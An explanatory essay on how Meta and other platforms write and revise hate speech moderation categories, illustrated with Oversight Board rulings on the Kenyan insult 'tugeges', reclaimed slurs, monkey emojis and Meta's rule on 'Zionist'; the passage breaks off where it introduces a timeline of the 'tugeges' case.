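# When moderation policy categories split under new slang, reclaimed slurs and novel harms

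## How platforms write moderation categories and how one comes to split

Content moderation is deciding which posts a social media platform will keep up, take down, label or show to fewer people. Large platforms do this with written categories, such as "slur", "harassment" or "nudity". A company defines each category in advance, publishes a version of the definition, and uses it to sort an enormous number of posts, mostly by machine. The people who write a category have certain cases in mind, but other cases eventually come up. A category splits when one rule turns out to cover cases that call for different outcomes, and the company has to divide the rule, add an exception or rewrite it.

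Meta, which runs Facebook, Instagram and Threads, publishes a good deal about how it moderates, and one Kenyan case went through most stages of that process. In February 2025 a Facebook user dismissed a statement by Rigathi Gachagua, Kenya's former deputy president, in a comment saying it was meant for "tugeges", a mocking word for his supporters. An automated system removed the comment. The case eventually reached the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions. The Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, published in December 2025, describes how the case got there.

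### The written rules

The top level of a platform's policy is the public rule. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, called the Hate Speech policy before January 2025, forbids direct attacks on people for a protected characteristic: race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. It protects age only in combination with another of these characteristics. The rule protects people but mostly not concepts or institutions, so users have far more room to insult a religion than its believers. Meta sorts the forbidden speech into two tiers. The upper tier includes dehumanizing comparisons, accusations of serious crime, certain historical stereotypes and slurs. The lower tier includes insults, calls for exclusion and some kinds of cursing. The policy protects migrants and refugees only from upper-tier attacks.

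People can attack a protected group without naming it. Meta treats certain terms as proxies "based on local nuance". A proxy might be the name of a neighborhood that locals understand to mean the ethnic group living there. Policy exceptions also allow some posts that contain prohibited words. A user may repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, or use it self-referentially or in an empowering way, as long as the intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* standard for ads, by contrast, bars slurs in any context.

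Reviewers work from internal guidance that is much more detailed than the public rules. The Intercept (2025) published examples from leaked Meta material. Reviewers were to allow a statement that migrants are no better than vomit, but remove a statement that Muslims make the writer want to throw up, because it claims that a group causes sickness. A careful reader of the public rule could predict the removal, since the rule lists similar phrases, but would find it hard to guess that the first statement was allowed.

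The slur list sits below the guidance. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* described in 2022 a separate list for each "market", a region or community, because the same language can carry different slurs in different countries. Regional teams study how people use a word and collect at least 50 posts containing it, and policy teams then judge the material against the rules. Staff audit the lists once a year. Meta says reviewers see listed words highlighted, and that they lean by default toward treating a post as a violation if it gives too little context to show a permitted use.

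Meta added "tugeges" to its list for Swahili markets in January 2024, after the word had spread during Kenya's 2022 election. Its analysts took the word to mean "retarded Kikuyu". The Kikuyu are Kenya's largest ethnic group, and Gachagua is Kikuyu himself. The word comes from a Kikuyu verb meaning to stare in puzzlement.

### From detection to appeal

A classifier is a model that sorts posts into classes. Platforms train classifiers on datasets to recognize different kinds of violation, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Meta's classifiers score a post on how likely it is to violate policy, how severe the violation would be and how fast the post is spreading, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). Meta can configure the system to remove a post outright or queue it for human review.

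A moderation system's mistakes depend heavily on how confident it must be before it acts. A low threshold leads to over-removal, where the system takes down more posts that the rules allow, while a high one leads to under-removal, where it leaves up more posts that the rules forbid. Early in the Israel–Gaza war that began in October 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for content from the region. According to the Oversight Board, this reduced the chance of missing violations but also led to drastic removal of posts that broke no rule.

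Overall error rates are hard to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produce in a quarter. That could still be a large number of mistakes, since 0.1% of 100 billion items is 100 million. The figure also gives little idea of how often a removal is mistaken, because the denominator is everything posted, and nobody would consider removing nearly all of it.

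In the Kenyan case, the automated system was searching for listed slurs. Since January 2025, Meta has generally waited for user reports and other outside signals before removing hateful conduct, but it kept automatic removal running in Kenya because campaigning for the 2027 election had already begun. The system therefore removed the comment without human review.

A newer stage is the AI moderator, a large language model that judges posts against a policy. It can take the written policy as instructions when it judges a post (policy-as-prompt), whereas a classifier has to learn from labelled examples. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) records that Meta told the Board it uses its language models for a second opinion on enforcement decisions, with a focus on posts already flagged for removal. Used this way, the models can reduce over-removal but do little about hateful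 posts that no other system has flagged. Their role is growing. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would rely on advanced AI for work it had been buying from outside vendors.

Posts that automated systems can't settle may go to human reviewers. Meta ranks the queue by severity, virality and likelihood of a violation, so a user's report does not guarantee human review. Software routes each post by language and region. A reviewer who is unsure can escalate the post to subject matter experts on the Global Operations or Content Policy teams, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Reviewers' decisions then become training data for the classifiers.

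When removal is automated, a single human mistake can spread quickly. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of images that Meta's systems remove automatically. Of the 215 users who appealed the removals, 98% won, but the Oversight Board found that Meta had left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

A removal can also bring a strike against the account. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, most first strikes on Facebook bring only a warning, the seventh brings a one-day ban on posting, and the tenth brings a 30-day ban. Strikes expire after a year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*, and disappear if Meta restores the post. Meta's reply to the Kenyan ruling, *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025), adds that users can erase a first strike by taking a short course, and that more than 80% of those who start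 the course finish it.

Other platforms use many of the same parts but arrange them differently. Reddit leaves much of the work to volunteers, who write and enforce extra rules for their own communities. According to The Verge Today, TikTok's 2023 strike system counts strikes by category and permanently bans an account once its strikes in any one category reach an undisclosed threshold.

Users can appeal when a platform removes their post. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. Eight in ten of those users chose to explain themselves; of these, one in three selected "it was a joke" and one in five said they had meant to raise awareness. The Kenyan commenter also appealed, but a moderator found a listed slur in the comment and upheld the removal.

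### The Oversight Board

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can make a final appeal to the Oversight Board, which selected its first cases in December 2020. Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust and appoints the trustees, but under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), the trustees may not remove a member over a content decision. The Board chooses its own cases and takes very few.

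The Oversight Board's ruling on whether a post stays up or comes down binds Meta, unless carrying it out could break the law. For identical posts in a parallel context, Meta only has to consider whether applying the ruling is technically and operationally feasible. Meta must respond to the Board's recommendations about rules and enforcement, but it doesn't have to follow them. Policy advisory opinions, which Meta can request on general questions, aren't binding either. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and, by its own generous count, had committed to implementing 80% of them or to exploring whether it could. When a category splits, the Board can therefore settle what happens to a particular post but can only recommend a change to the rule.

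Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a standard case goes to a panel of five members, including at least one from the region most affected. The panel can consult linguists and other outside experts, and the whole Board reviews the draft. The target is 90 days from the announcement of the case, but the Kenyan case took just over six months. Urgent cases can go through an expedited review of at most 30 days, without a vote of the full Board.

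The Board may issue a summary decision when Meta admits a mistake and reverses itself after learning that the Board is considering the case. A panel approves the decision without involving the full Board or taking public comments. Summary decisions have no value as precedent, though the charter otherwise makes earlier rulings "highly persuasive" in similar cases.

In full rulings, the Board applies a three-part test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that limits how states may restrict speech. Meta is not a state, but it has committed to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, and the Board interprets that commitment as including the test.

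- *Legality*: the rule must be accessible, and precise enough for users to follow and for moderators to apply without unfettered discretion. The Board found the slur rule clear enough in the Kenyan case. That was perhaps a little kind to Meta, since in an earlier South African ruling the Oversight Board had asked the company to explain why the slur list was confidential. A user can read the definition but cannot look up a word.
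- *Legitimate aim*: the restriction must serve a recognized purpose, here protecting the rights of others. The Board accepted that the policy does so.
- *Necessity and proportionality*: the restriction must be able to achieve its aim, be the least intrusive means of doing so, and be in proportion to the interest it protects. The removal failed here. The comment was political criticism and attacked nobody for their ethnicity, so taking it down protected no one.

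### Three ways a category splits

A word can gain an opposite use. In 2025 a Facebook user in India posted a video about Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary. "Chamar" has long been a casteist insult against Dalits, the communities at the bottom of the caste order, but many Dalits have reclaimed the slur and now use it with pride. Meta removed the video and restored it only after the Oversight Board asked about the case, one of five in the Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026). Banning a word removes tributes along with insults unless the policy makes an exception. "Tugeges" fits this pattern less closely, since many Kenyans had widened it from a jibe at Kikuyu voters to a jibe at anyone who votes out of blind loyalty.

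Users can also express an old meaning with a new sign. A commenter on an Instagram video condemning racism in Ireland used a row of monkey emojis to mean Black people and looked forward to having "fun" with them out in the street. The comparison is centuries old, and Meta names it expressly in its rule. But people mostly use the emoji innocently. When the Oversight Board examined the 150 public posts using it that had the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram, it found mainly monkey videos, memes and pranks. The Irish comment is an example of coded hate, which is hateful meaning in a form that looks harmless to outsiders. Where the emoji helps a post get past automated systems, it is also algospeak. Banning the emoji would remove harmless posts too, so Meta has to use context to separate hateful uses from innocent ones.

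Some rules also lack words for new harms. The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) quotes Meta's bullying policy as prohibiting "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings", a phrase that suits a time when somebody had to edit or draw such a picture by hand. Anyone with a photograph of a person can now use an AI tool to generate a sexualized image at little or no cost, with no photoshopping in the ordinary sense. The Board has advised platforms to base such rules on the missing consent of the person shown, which should keep the rules applicable as tools change, and to treat signs of AI generation as evidence that consent is missing.

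### Bad rules and good rules badly enforced

A wrong outcome may come from a bad rule, or from a sound rule that people or machines applied badly. One way to tell which is to imagine a reviewer who knows the language, sees the whole context and follows the guidance to the letter. If that reviewer would still get the case wrong, the rule is at fault.

The "tugeges" case was a rule failure because Meta's slur list still included the word, although it no longer fitted Meta's own definition of a slur. The Board accepted that Meta's automation and reviewers had followed internal guidance when they removed the comment. A better classifier would only have found the comment sooner. Meta dropped the word from the list in July 2025, after the Board began asking questions, and restored the comment five months after its author posted it.

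Meta's rule already forbade the comparison in the emoji cases, so the failure was in enforcement rather than in the policy's wording. In a companion case from Brazil, a classifier scored the post as harmless, and a fault in Meta's tools later sent it to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese.

Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify. The five removals were formally enforcement failures, because the policy allows self-referential and empowering uses. But it allows them only where the speaker's intention is clear, and the default leans toward removing slurs that lack context. A reviewer who removes a short comment containing one affectionate word may be roughly following the guidance. The Oversight Board classed the five cases as over-enforcement and pointed to five earlier decisions about similar errors. With so many similar errors, it is reasonable to suspect a problem with the exception itself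 as well as with how reviewers apply it.

The Board's published record skews the picture further. The Board can issue a summary decision only where Meta has already agreed that it misapplied its own policy, so almost all of these decisions concern enforcement failures. Cases in which Meta stands by its reading of a rule go to full review, and the Board questions the rule itself mostly in those cases. The number of overturned removals therefore doesn't show how often Meta's categories are at fault.

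## What published rule changes show

The Oversight Board rules on only a small fraction of the disputes over Meta's decisions. Rule changes provide broader evidence, because companies often add exceptions or delete bans in response to cases where the old wording worked badly. The change log on Meta's old hate speech page lists 25 dates between May 2018 and February 2024. A dated text is good evidence of what a company told its users at the time, but much weaker evidence of what its reviewers did.

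### Meta's rule on "Zionist"

A Zionist is a supporter of the movement for a Jewish state, and Meta does not protect people for their political beliefs. But some users write "Zionists" when they mean Jews or Israelis, whom Meta does protect. Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to 'Zionist'* announced a new rule for the word on July 9, 2024.

Until then, Meta had treated "Zionist" as a proxy term in two cases, when a post compared Zionists to rats, a familiar antisemitic image, and when the context made clear that the writer meant Jews or Israelis. Meta's example of the second was a post that mentions Jews celebrating Passover and then says that the writer hates "those Zionists".

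Meta called these circumstances narrow, but its instructions to reviewers made the second one fairly wide. The Intercept published part of the internal guidance in 2021, when it had apparently been in force for about two years. Without other context, reviewers had to assume that a comment attacking Zionists under a post that mentioned Jews or Israelis was about Jews or Israelis, and delete it. In the guidance's examples, reviewers were to delete a comment cursing Zionists under a post about Israeli settlers who refused to leave houses built on Palestinian territory, but leave up a comment calling Zionists awful under a post about the Zionist movement turning 60. The settlers example is odd because the settlements are a political dispute, and a person angry about them may well have meant the political movement.

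For the 2024 revision, Meta consulted 145 stakeholders, including historians, political scientists, civil rights groups and free speech advocates. They did not agree. Many took "Zionists" to mean Jews or Israelis, especially next to old conspiracy theories about Jewish power. Many others took it to mean the followers of an ideology, and most often the Israeli government and its supporters. Meta decided to remove attacks on Zionists that are not explicitly about the political movement, and named five kinds:

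- claims that they run the world or control the media
- dehumanizing comparisons, for example to pigs, filth or vermin
- calls for physical harm
- denials of existence
- mockery for having a disease

The table applies the published wording to five made-up sentences, each read alone, with no context to show whom the writer means.

| Sentence | Before July 2024 | After July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Zionists are rats." | Comes down | Comes down |
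| "Zionists are pigs." | Stays up | Comes down |
| "Zionists tell the newspapers what to print." | Stays up | Comes down |
| "Zionists should stop building settlements." | Stays up | Stays up |
| "Zionists are criminals." | Stays up | Undecided; Meta asked the Oversight Board |

The main argument for the change was that a ban on antisemitic abuse achieves little if users can evade it by swapping one word. Jewish Insider's *Meta updates hate speech policy on term 'Zionist'* reports that CyberWell, a group that monitors online antisemitism, gave Meta an analysis of posts that used "Zionist" in place of "Jew" and often escaped detection. The World Jewish Congress and the American Jewish Committee welcomed the rule, according to The New York Sun's *Facebook Will Remove Content That Uses 'Zionist' as Proxy for Antisemitic Hate*. The argument is strongest for the claim about newspapers, which repeats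 an old accusation against Jews almost word for word.

7amleh (2024), a Palestinian digital rights group, objected to the new rule in a joint statement with Jewish Voice for Peace, an anti-Zionist Jewish organization. They pointed out that many Jews oppose Zionism and many Zionists are not Jewish, so a rule that lets one word stand for the other misrepresents both. They also feared that Palestinians would be unable to criticize the ideology they hold responsible for what is happening to them. They conceded that the rule did not fully equate Zionism with Judaism, but thought it came "dangerously close".

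On the wording alone, the objection seems overstated. A user can still call Zionism unjust or colonial, and loses little by having to do so without comparing Zionists to pigs. "Denials of existence" is a harder case, because a person who writes that Zionists shouldn't exist may be wishing for the end of an ideology. The objection is also stronger for enforcement. The rule exempts posts that are explicitly about the political movement, but a four-word reply rarely makes its subject explicit. Under the earlier guidance, a mention of Israeli settlers was enough to count against the commenter. Meta acknowledged that its reviewers and automated tools often have limited context.

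### The Board on criminals and on a slogan

Meta's hate speech rule then forbade comparing any protected group to criminals. The rule was hard to apply to nationalities, because someone who calls "the Americans" criminals is often talking about their government. Meta referred three posts to the Oversight Board, none of which used the word "Zionist". The Board ruled on them in *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (September 2024).

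The Board restored an Arabic post that called both Russians and Americans criminals but said the Americans were "more honorable" for admitting it. The Board reasoned that a comparison between two powers was most likely about states. It upheld the removal of a reply reading "Genocide … all Israelis are criminals" and of a comment calling all Indians rapists. A minority would have left both up because Meta had not shown that milder measures, such as labels or limits on sharing, would fail.

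The Board also proposed an exception for allegations where the actors or the crimes "imply a reference to a state". Such actors would include soldiers, police and officials, and such crimes would include atrocities. It suggested that Meta compile lists of both so that ordinary reviewers could apply the exception quickly. The Board rejected Meta's alternative of leaving the distinction to its specialists, because most posts would never reach them.

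The proposed signals are less objective than the Board hoped. Genocide is the kind of crime that points to a state, yet the majority gave more weight to the word "all" and allowed the removal of the reply about Israelis. A reviewer applying the draft exception literally could defend the opposite result. The Board also contradicted itself on grammar. In its summary, it treats "the Americans" as a sign that the writer means the whole people, but in the full decision it suggests that "the" may refer to a particular group.

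In November 2024, Meta promised only to explore the exception (*Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality*, 2024). Less than seven weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy. The current policy treats "basic criminality" as a lower-tier insult, keeps violent crime in the upper tier, and has no exception for states. It doesn't mention Zionists, so users still can't tell from it how Meta would treat the last sentence in the table.

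Earlier that September, the Oversight Board had considered another disputed expression in *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024). The slogan refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean. Some people hear it as a call to destroy Israel and drive out its Jews, while others use it to call for equal rights and Palestinian self-determination. The Board reviewed three posts from November 2023, one of which had drawn about 8 million views and reports from 937 users. It agreed with Meta that all three should stay up.

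The Board split over how Meta should treat the slogan in future. A minority wanted Meta to presume that the slogan glorifies Hamas, which adopted it in its 2017 charter, unless the post clearly shows otherwise. The majority rejected any ban or default removal, and also opposed using the slogan as a signal for sending posts to review. The Board's researchers had found it mostly in posts about the war's effect on Palestinians, calls for a ceasefire and celebrations of Palestinian rights. The Board acknowledged that the research tool did not cover posts Meta had already removed, which would have included the worst uses.

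Accepting a special rule for "Zionist" is consistent with rejecting one for the slogan, because whether a post breaks the rules can depend on what "Zionist" means. "Zionists are pigs" breaks the hate speech rule only if "Zionists" stands for a protected group, so Meta has to decide what the word means. A post that contains the slogan and calls for killing Jews would break the rules even without the slogan. The Board never directly tested the "Zionist" rule, though one of the three posts condemned "Zionist Israeli occupiers" and the Board found no hate speech in it.

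Companies have a limited number of ways to repair a category that no longer works. They can list a term, require a second signal, divide the category, add an exception or withdraw the rule. Many revisions combine several of these.

### Listing a term

Adding a word to a list is the quickest fix, since software can start detecting it the same day. But it also leads the platform to remove posts it should keep, as happened with "tugeges". A list also needs constant upkeep. Twitch's *Slurs Education Resource*, a training page from the live-streaming platform, warns that a word that was not a slur before may be one now.

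Twitch's *Community Guidelines* allow some slurs as terms of endearment or in an empowering way, and let users recount being called one. But they ban one racial slur "under any circumstances". This makes the rule certain, but read literally, it also stops a victim from repeating the word to describe the abuse. Twitch keeps the rest of its list secret to make evasion harder, so users must guess which other words are on it.

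Some abuse has no fixed vocabulary. In December 2023 the chat platform Discord extended its ban on repeated, demeaning slurs to include "deadnaming or misgendering a transgender person", according to PinkNews' *Discord bans misgendering and deadnaming in update to hateful conduct policy* (2023). Deadnaming means using the name a transgender person had before transition, and misgendering means referring to someone as the wrong gender. Moderators cannot identify deadnaming from a word list, because an ordinary first name is a deadname only when used for particular people, so they have to know something about the target.

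### Requiring a second signal

A platform can instead act on a word only when something else in the post suggests harm. Meta's "Zionist" rule works this way, and Twitch adopted a similar one later in 2024. Twitch's guidelines allow "Zionist settlers keep encroaching Palestinian borders" but prohibit "Zionist" followed by the name of an animal. According to PC Gamer's *Twitch forbids the use of 'Zionist' to 'attack or demean'*, the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, had recommended the change but said it would watch Twitch's enforcement skeptically.

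This repair spares most ordinary uses of the word, but somebody has to choose the second signal, and a poor choice brings back the over-removal. In spring 2026 Meta added a rule on "antifa", short for antifascism, to its policy on violence. The Intercept's *Facebook and Instagram Tighten Censorship Rules for Saying "Antifa"* described the internal documents. Meta now treats a post containing the word as a potential violation if it also contains a "content-level threat signal". These signals reasonably include announcing that you will bring a weapon to an event, but they also include a picture of a weapon, military language, or a reference to theft, vandalism or past violence, including historic wars.

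The second signal in the "Zionist" rule is an attack on people, while several in the "antifa" rule are only subjects that people discuss. Read literally, the "antifa" rule could therefore apply to a news report that antifa activists deny breaking a window, or a post comparing them to Second World War soldiers. Meta may have further guidance that exempts such posts. Its spokesperson pointed to a public report from March that mentions threat signals but, according to The Intercept, doesn't explain what they are.

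Meta already had a more careful version of this method. To remove a veiled threat, it requires both a threat signal in the post and evidence from its context, such as local experts confirming that the statement could lead to imminent violence. This takes far more work than matching two lists and would be hard to do for millions of posts.

### Dividing the category

Meta bans support for groups and people it has designated as dangerous, including terrorist organizations and drug cartels. For years it also banned "praise" of them, which included "speaking positively about" a listed group. People in places where such a group governs or runs for office could hardly discuss politics without risking the removal of their posts. In an internal memo obtained by The Intercept in 2023, Meta admitted that its "catch-all policy approach" was removing social and political discussion.

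The memo divided praise into "references" and "glorification", which is still forbidden. A reference may stay up if it falls into one of 11 contexts, such as elections, peace talks, disaster relief, news reporting or satire. The post has to mention the context explicitly, and "the onus is on the user to prove" that it fits. This rule helps a journalist who writes in full sentences more than a resident who comments "they reopened the clinic" under a photo.

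The Intercept judged the new definition almost identical to the old one, but the wordings quoted in the Oversight Board's ruling on the slogan suggest a modest narrowing. The old ban also covered positive remarks and ideological alignment, while the new one concentrates on justifying violent or hateful acts. The boundary is still hard to draw. Although the guidance allowed "analysis and commentary", it told reviewers to delete a post arguing that the September 11 attacks would not have happened without American aggression abroad. It told them to leave up a post that responded to Taliban advances by suggesting that the United States reassess its strategy. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found it hard to see a general principle behind the examples.

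Some splits may change very little. TikTok's *Update to Offensive Content (June 2026)* (2026) split one advertising policy into "Hate Speech & Discrimination" and "Bullying & Harassment". TikTok said this would improve consistency, transparency and enforcement, but gave no example of an ad that it would now treat differently.

Even when a category splits cleanly, reviewers have to decide which side of the line a case is on. That matters if the consequences differ, as they do at Twitch. Twitch treats harassment as hateful conduct, with a higher penalty, when it targets someone for a protected characteristic. It may wait for the target of ordinary harassment to show that the behavior was unwelcome, but it acts on hateful conduct whoever reports it. The consequences of insulting a gay streamer could therefore depend on whether the reviewer thinks the insult was about his sexuality or his gaming.

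### Adding an exception

An exception keeps the general ban but allows the uses that the platform wants to protect. In December 2025 YouTube expanded its exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material to cover content in the public interest. Naidu (2025), in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*, recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks platforms' terms. The examples are parliamentary proceedings, campaign speeches and debates over government actions. They plainly cover a politician giving a speech, but it is less clear whether a viewer who repeats the politician's words in a comment gets the same protection.

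Each exception gives reviewers another thing to check and gives abusive users a possible way to disguise abuse, so platforms set conditions. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* requires an educational video to provide the necessary context in its images or sound, because an explanation in the title or description is not enough. This makes sense for videos that people copy and share without their descriptions, but a historian who uploads raw footage with a careful written introduction could have it removed.

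Meta's January 2025 rewrite of its hate speech rules contains a more contentious exception. The old text forbade calling people mentally ill because of any protected characteristic. The new text still treats such allegations as insults, but allows them "when based on gender or sexual orientation". Meta cites political and religious debate as the reason. But the exception is not limited to such debate, so this policy appears to allow a stranger to post the allegation under a gay teenager's holiday photo. EFF noted that the same allegation against other protected groups was still a violation. A narrower exception could have protected political arguments about gender without allowing the insult everywhere.

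The rewrite also changed who has to make their intentions clear. Meta previously expected this of anyone relying on its allowances, whether for quoting slurs, reclaiming them or restricting a support group to women. The condition now applies only to quoted speech and to self-referential or empowering uses. Users who "call for exclusion or use insulting language" while discussing transgender rights, immigration or homosexuality do not have to meet it. A Dalit user reclaiming a caste slur must therefore still make that intention clear to a reviewer, while someone insulting a minority in a political argument on these topics does not have to clarify theirs.

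### Withdrawing the rule

A company can also decide that a ban was a mistake. In July 2024 Meta said it would end its blanket ban on "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", after the Oversight Board found that the ban did not account for the word's several meanings and removed posts that did not condone violence. Withdrawing a ban ends the over-removal at once, but it also allows any harmful speech the ban had been stopping. Withdrawal seems worthwhile when most of the removed posts were harmless.

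Meta withdrew much more in its January 2025 rewrite. It dropped its bans on denying that a protected group exists and on comparing one to feces, filth or disease. It also deleted examples of forbidden contempt, including "I hate" and "I despise", although it still promises in the policy's introduction to remove "expressions of contempt". Fortune (2025) reported that Meta also cut the introduction's statement that hate speech creates intimidation and may promote offline violence.

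These deletions also made the rule on "Zionist" unclear. In July 2024 Meta promised to remove denials of existence directed at Zionists, reasoning that the word often stands for Jews or Israelis. Six months later its public rules no longer forbade denying the existence of Jews or Israelis. Meta also removed "filth" from its list of dehumanizing comparisons, though "dirtiness" remains as a lower-tier insult. Either Meta protects people more when a user calls them Zionists than when he calls them Jews, which would be absurd, or part of the 2024 announcement has quietly lapsed.

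Meta also shortened its definition of a slur, removing a statement that slurs create an atmosphere of exclusion even when the target does not belong to the group concerned, as when someone uses an anti-gay slur against a straight man. The rest of the definition could still cover such a case, so the deletion may have changed how Meta treats such cases or only shortened the text.

Comparing texts line by line can make a withdrawal look larger than it was. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) uses Open Terms Archive's records to list what Meta had newly allowed, including comparing Black people to farm equipment, calling groups criminals and calling for their expulsion. But Meta's current text bans the farm equipment comparison as a harmful stereotype, still forbids calling a protected group terrorists or murderers, and prohibits general calls for exclusion. Meta had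 moved or narrowed those bans, but it had removed others on the list, such as the ban on denying a group's existence.

The reason for this rewrite also differed from those for most other repairs. Meta had changed its mind about which outcome it wanted, not about what "mentally ill" meant. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". There is a case for letting people discuss online what legislators discuss in public, and EFF itself had long criticized Meta for removing too much. But EFF objected that Meta applied the principle selectively, mostly to speech against LGBTQ people. Moderators could not settle that dispute by reading context better, because the two sides can agree on what a post means and still disagree about whether it should stay up.

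### Internal guidance and enforcement

Platforms may publish a rule long after it takes effect. Discord had adopted its rule on deadnaming internally a year before publishing it, according to MediaPost's *Discord Threatens To Ban Users For Mistreatment Of Trans People*. Meta's published rules reflected its change on "Zionist" five years late. In March 2021 its human rights chief told a Palestinian conference that the company had made "no decision" on treating the word as a proxy, although the leaked guidance dated from 2019.

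Companies also disagree with outsiders about whether a revision changed anything. In early 2025 YouTube deleted "gender identity and expression" from the groups its hate speech policy protects, as Tubefilter's *YouTube's removal of "gender identity" from hate speech rules has trans rights* (2025) reported. YouTube told critics that the policy had not changed. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, replied in its *2025 Social Media Safety Index* (2025) that the explicit protection was gone. Both statements can be true, since the list still includes "Sex, Gender, or Sexual Orientation" and reviewers may read "gender" broadly. Twitch presented its "Zionist" rule as both a change and a clarification, announcing that it applied "starting today" but placing it among notes that supposedly only clarify existing policy.

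Evidence about enforcement would help, but little of it is public. After the ruling on criminal allegations, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish its audits of how accurately people and machines enforce the hate speech policy, in a form that allows comparison between languages or regions. Meta agreed only to share global figures with the Board in confidence. Better figures would still need careful interpretation, because in January 2025 Meta both relaxed its rules and cut back automatic detection of hateful conduct. A fall in removals after that date could come from either change.

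## Rulings on reclaimed slurs, a shifting insult and a hateful emoji

Oversight Board rulings show more about how Meta enforces its rules than the published rules do, because the Board can ask Meta how many people reviewed a post, what each of them decided and which word triggered a removal. In some of these cases Meta took down posts that attacked nobody, and in others it left up posts that used a racist term or compared Black people to monkeys.

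### Reclaimed slurs

In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted a series of pictures, each showing an Arabic word that people use to insult men they consider effeminate. The caption, in Arabic and English, explained that the user did not "condone or encourage" the words, had suffered abuse with one of them, and wanted to reclaim their power. Few posts could fit Meta's exceptions more plainly, yet five reviewers disagreed about it. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) gives the sequence:

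1. One user reported the post for nudity or sexual activity, and the reviewer left it up.
2. Another user reported it for sexual solicitation, and a second reviewer removed it as hate speech.
3. The author appealed, and a third reviewer restored it.
4. Somebody reported it as hate speech, and a fourth reviewer removed it again.
5. The author appealed again, and a fifth reviewer upheld the removal.

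The author then appealed to the Board. Before the Board selected the case, a Meta employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form, and an in-house team restored the post. The Board pointed out that this safeguard only helps posts that Meta's staff come across, which are more likely to be in English or from accounts with many American followers.

All five reviewers spoke fluent Arabic. Meta could not explain why they disagreed, because it does not ask reviewers to record their reasons. The Board suspected that the cause was the internal guidance, which exists only in English, and recommended translating it into Modern Standard Arabic. Meta refused, saying in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures* that the guidance changes so often that translations would fall behind. Translation might help in general, but the lack of it seems a weak explanation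 of this case, because the caption also stated the author's intention in English and a reviewer could have compared that directly with the English guidance.

It is at least as likely that some reviewers concentrated on a single picture. Meta said the removals were based on the pictures of two words, and Instagram removes a whole series if one picture in it breaks the rules. In a later case, about a protest poem in Argentina, the Board asked Meta to ensure that reviewers can see the entire series even when the system sends them only one image. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta was still in the early stages of considering this.

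The author also told the Board that homophobic trolls mass-report the account. After the post was restored on appeal, the next report went to a new reviewer, who removed it again. If each review has a one in ten chance of wrongly removing a harmless post, a post that goes through five independent reviews has about a 41% chance of being wrongly removed at least once. People who attract hostile reports will therefore lose more posts, even if reviewers treat every post alike.

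Meta was still making similar errors in 2025. The Oversight Board's 2026 bundle covers five posts that users published between April and November of that year, including the Indian video about Udaiya Chamar. Meta removed all five and later gave its reasons for restoring each.

| Post | Meta's reason for restoring it | Whom the word describes |
|---|---|---|
| Greece: a drag queen uses a Greek slur for gay men in a podcast clip | Self-referential use | The speaker |
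| Germany: a user filming in Berlin uses a Turkish slur for gay men | Self-referential use | The speaker |
| Ecuador: a commenter twice calls another user "my cholo" | "Cholo" is often endearing in Ecuador, so the context is positive | A friend |
| United States: in a rap battle, a white rapper repeats a Black rapper's lines with "cracker" in place of the N-word | Self-referential use, with first-person phrases such as "one of my crackers" | Apparently other members of the speaker's group |
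| India: a video tells the story of Udaiya Chamar | The word can raise awareness of Dalits' historical struggles, and the caption supports that reading | A historical figure |

In its ordinary sense, "self-referential" fits only the Greek and German posts. The term fits the rap battle too if it includes talking about one's own group. The Ecuadorian commenter was describing a friend, and the ruling doesn't mention the commenter's own background. The Indian video is about a man whose name includes the word, and a historian of any caste could have told the story the same way.

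Meta's policy also allows "empowering" uses, which fits the Indian video but only loosely fits a friendly greeting under a photo of a band. In its statement on the Oversight Board decision, Meta said it also allows slurs in a positive context, or where they highlight historical realities. The public Hateful Conduct policy lists neither exception, although Meta's 2022 explanation of its slur lists refers to "explicitly positive" uses. The Ecuadorian commenter could have read the rule carefully and still not found the exception under which the comment was eventually allowed.

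An exception for self-reference also has a practical flaw, because the reviewer has to know who is speaking. It would be easier to ask whether the post attacks anyone, and all five posts would pass that test. But Meta's ban covers any post that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs", and friendly uses need an exception only because of the word "describes". Meta could delete that word, but users could then casually refer to their neighbors by a slur as long as they said nothing else against them, and many of the neighbors would reasonably take that as an attack. People the Board consulted in the Arabic case similarly worried that some listeners will go on hearing a slur whatever the speaker intends, so a platform can hardly declare a word fully reclaimed and stop reviewing how it is used.

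### An insult that changed faster than the list

"Tugeges", the Kenyan insult, was on Meta's slur list for about 18 months. These dates come from the Oversight Board's ruling and from Meta's reply to the Oversight Board:

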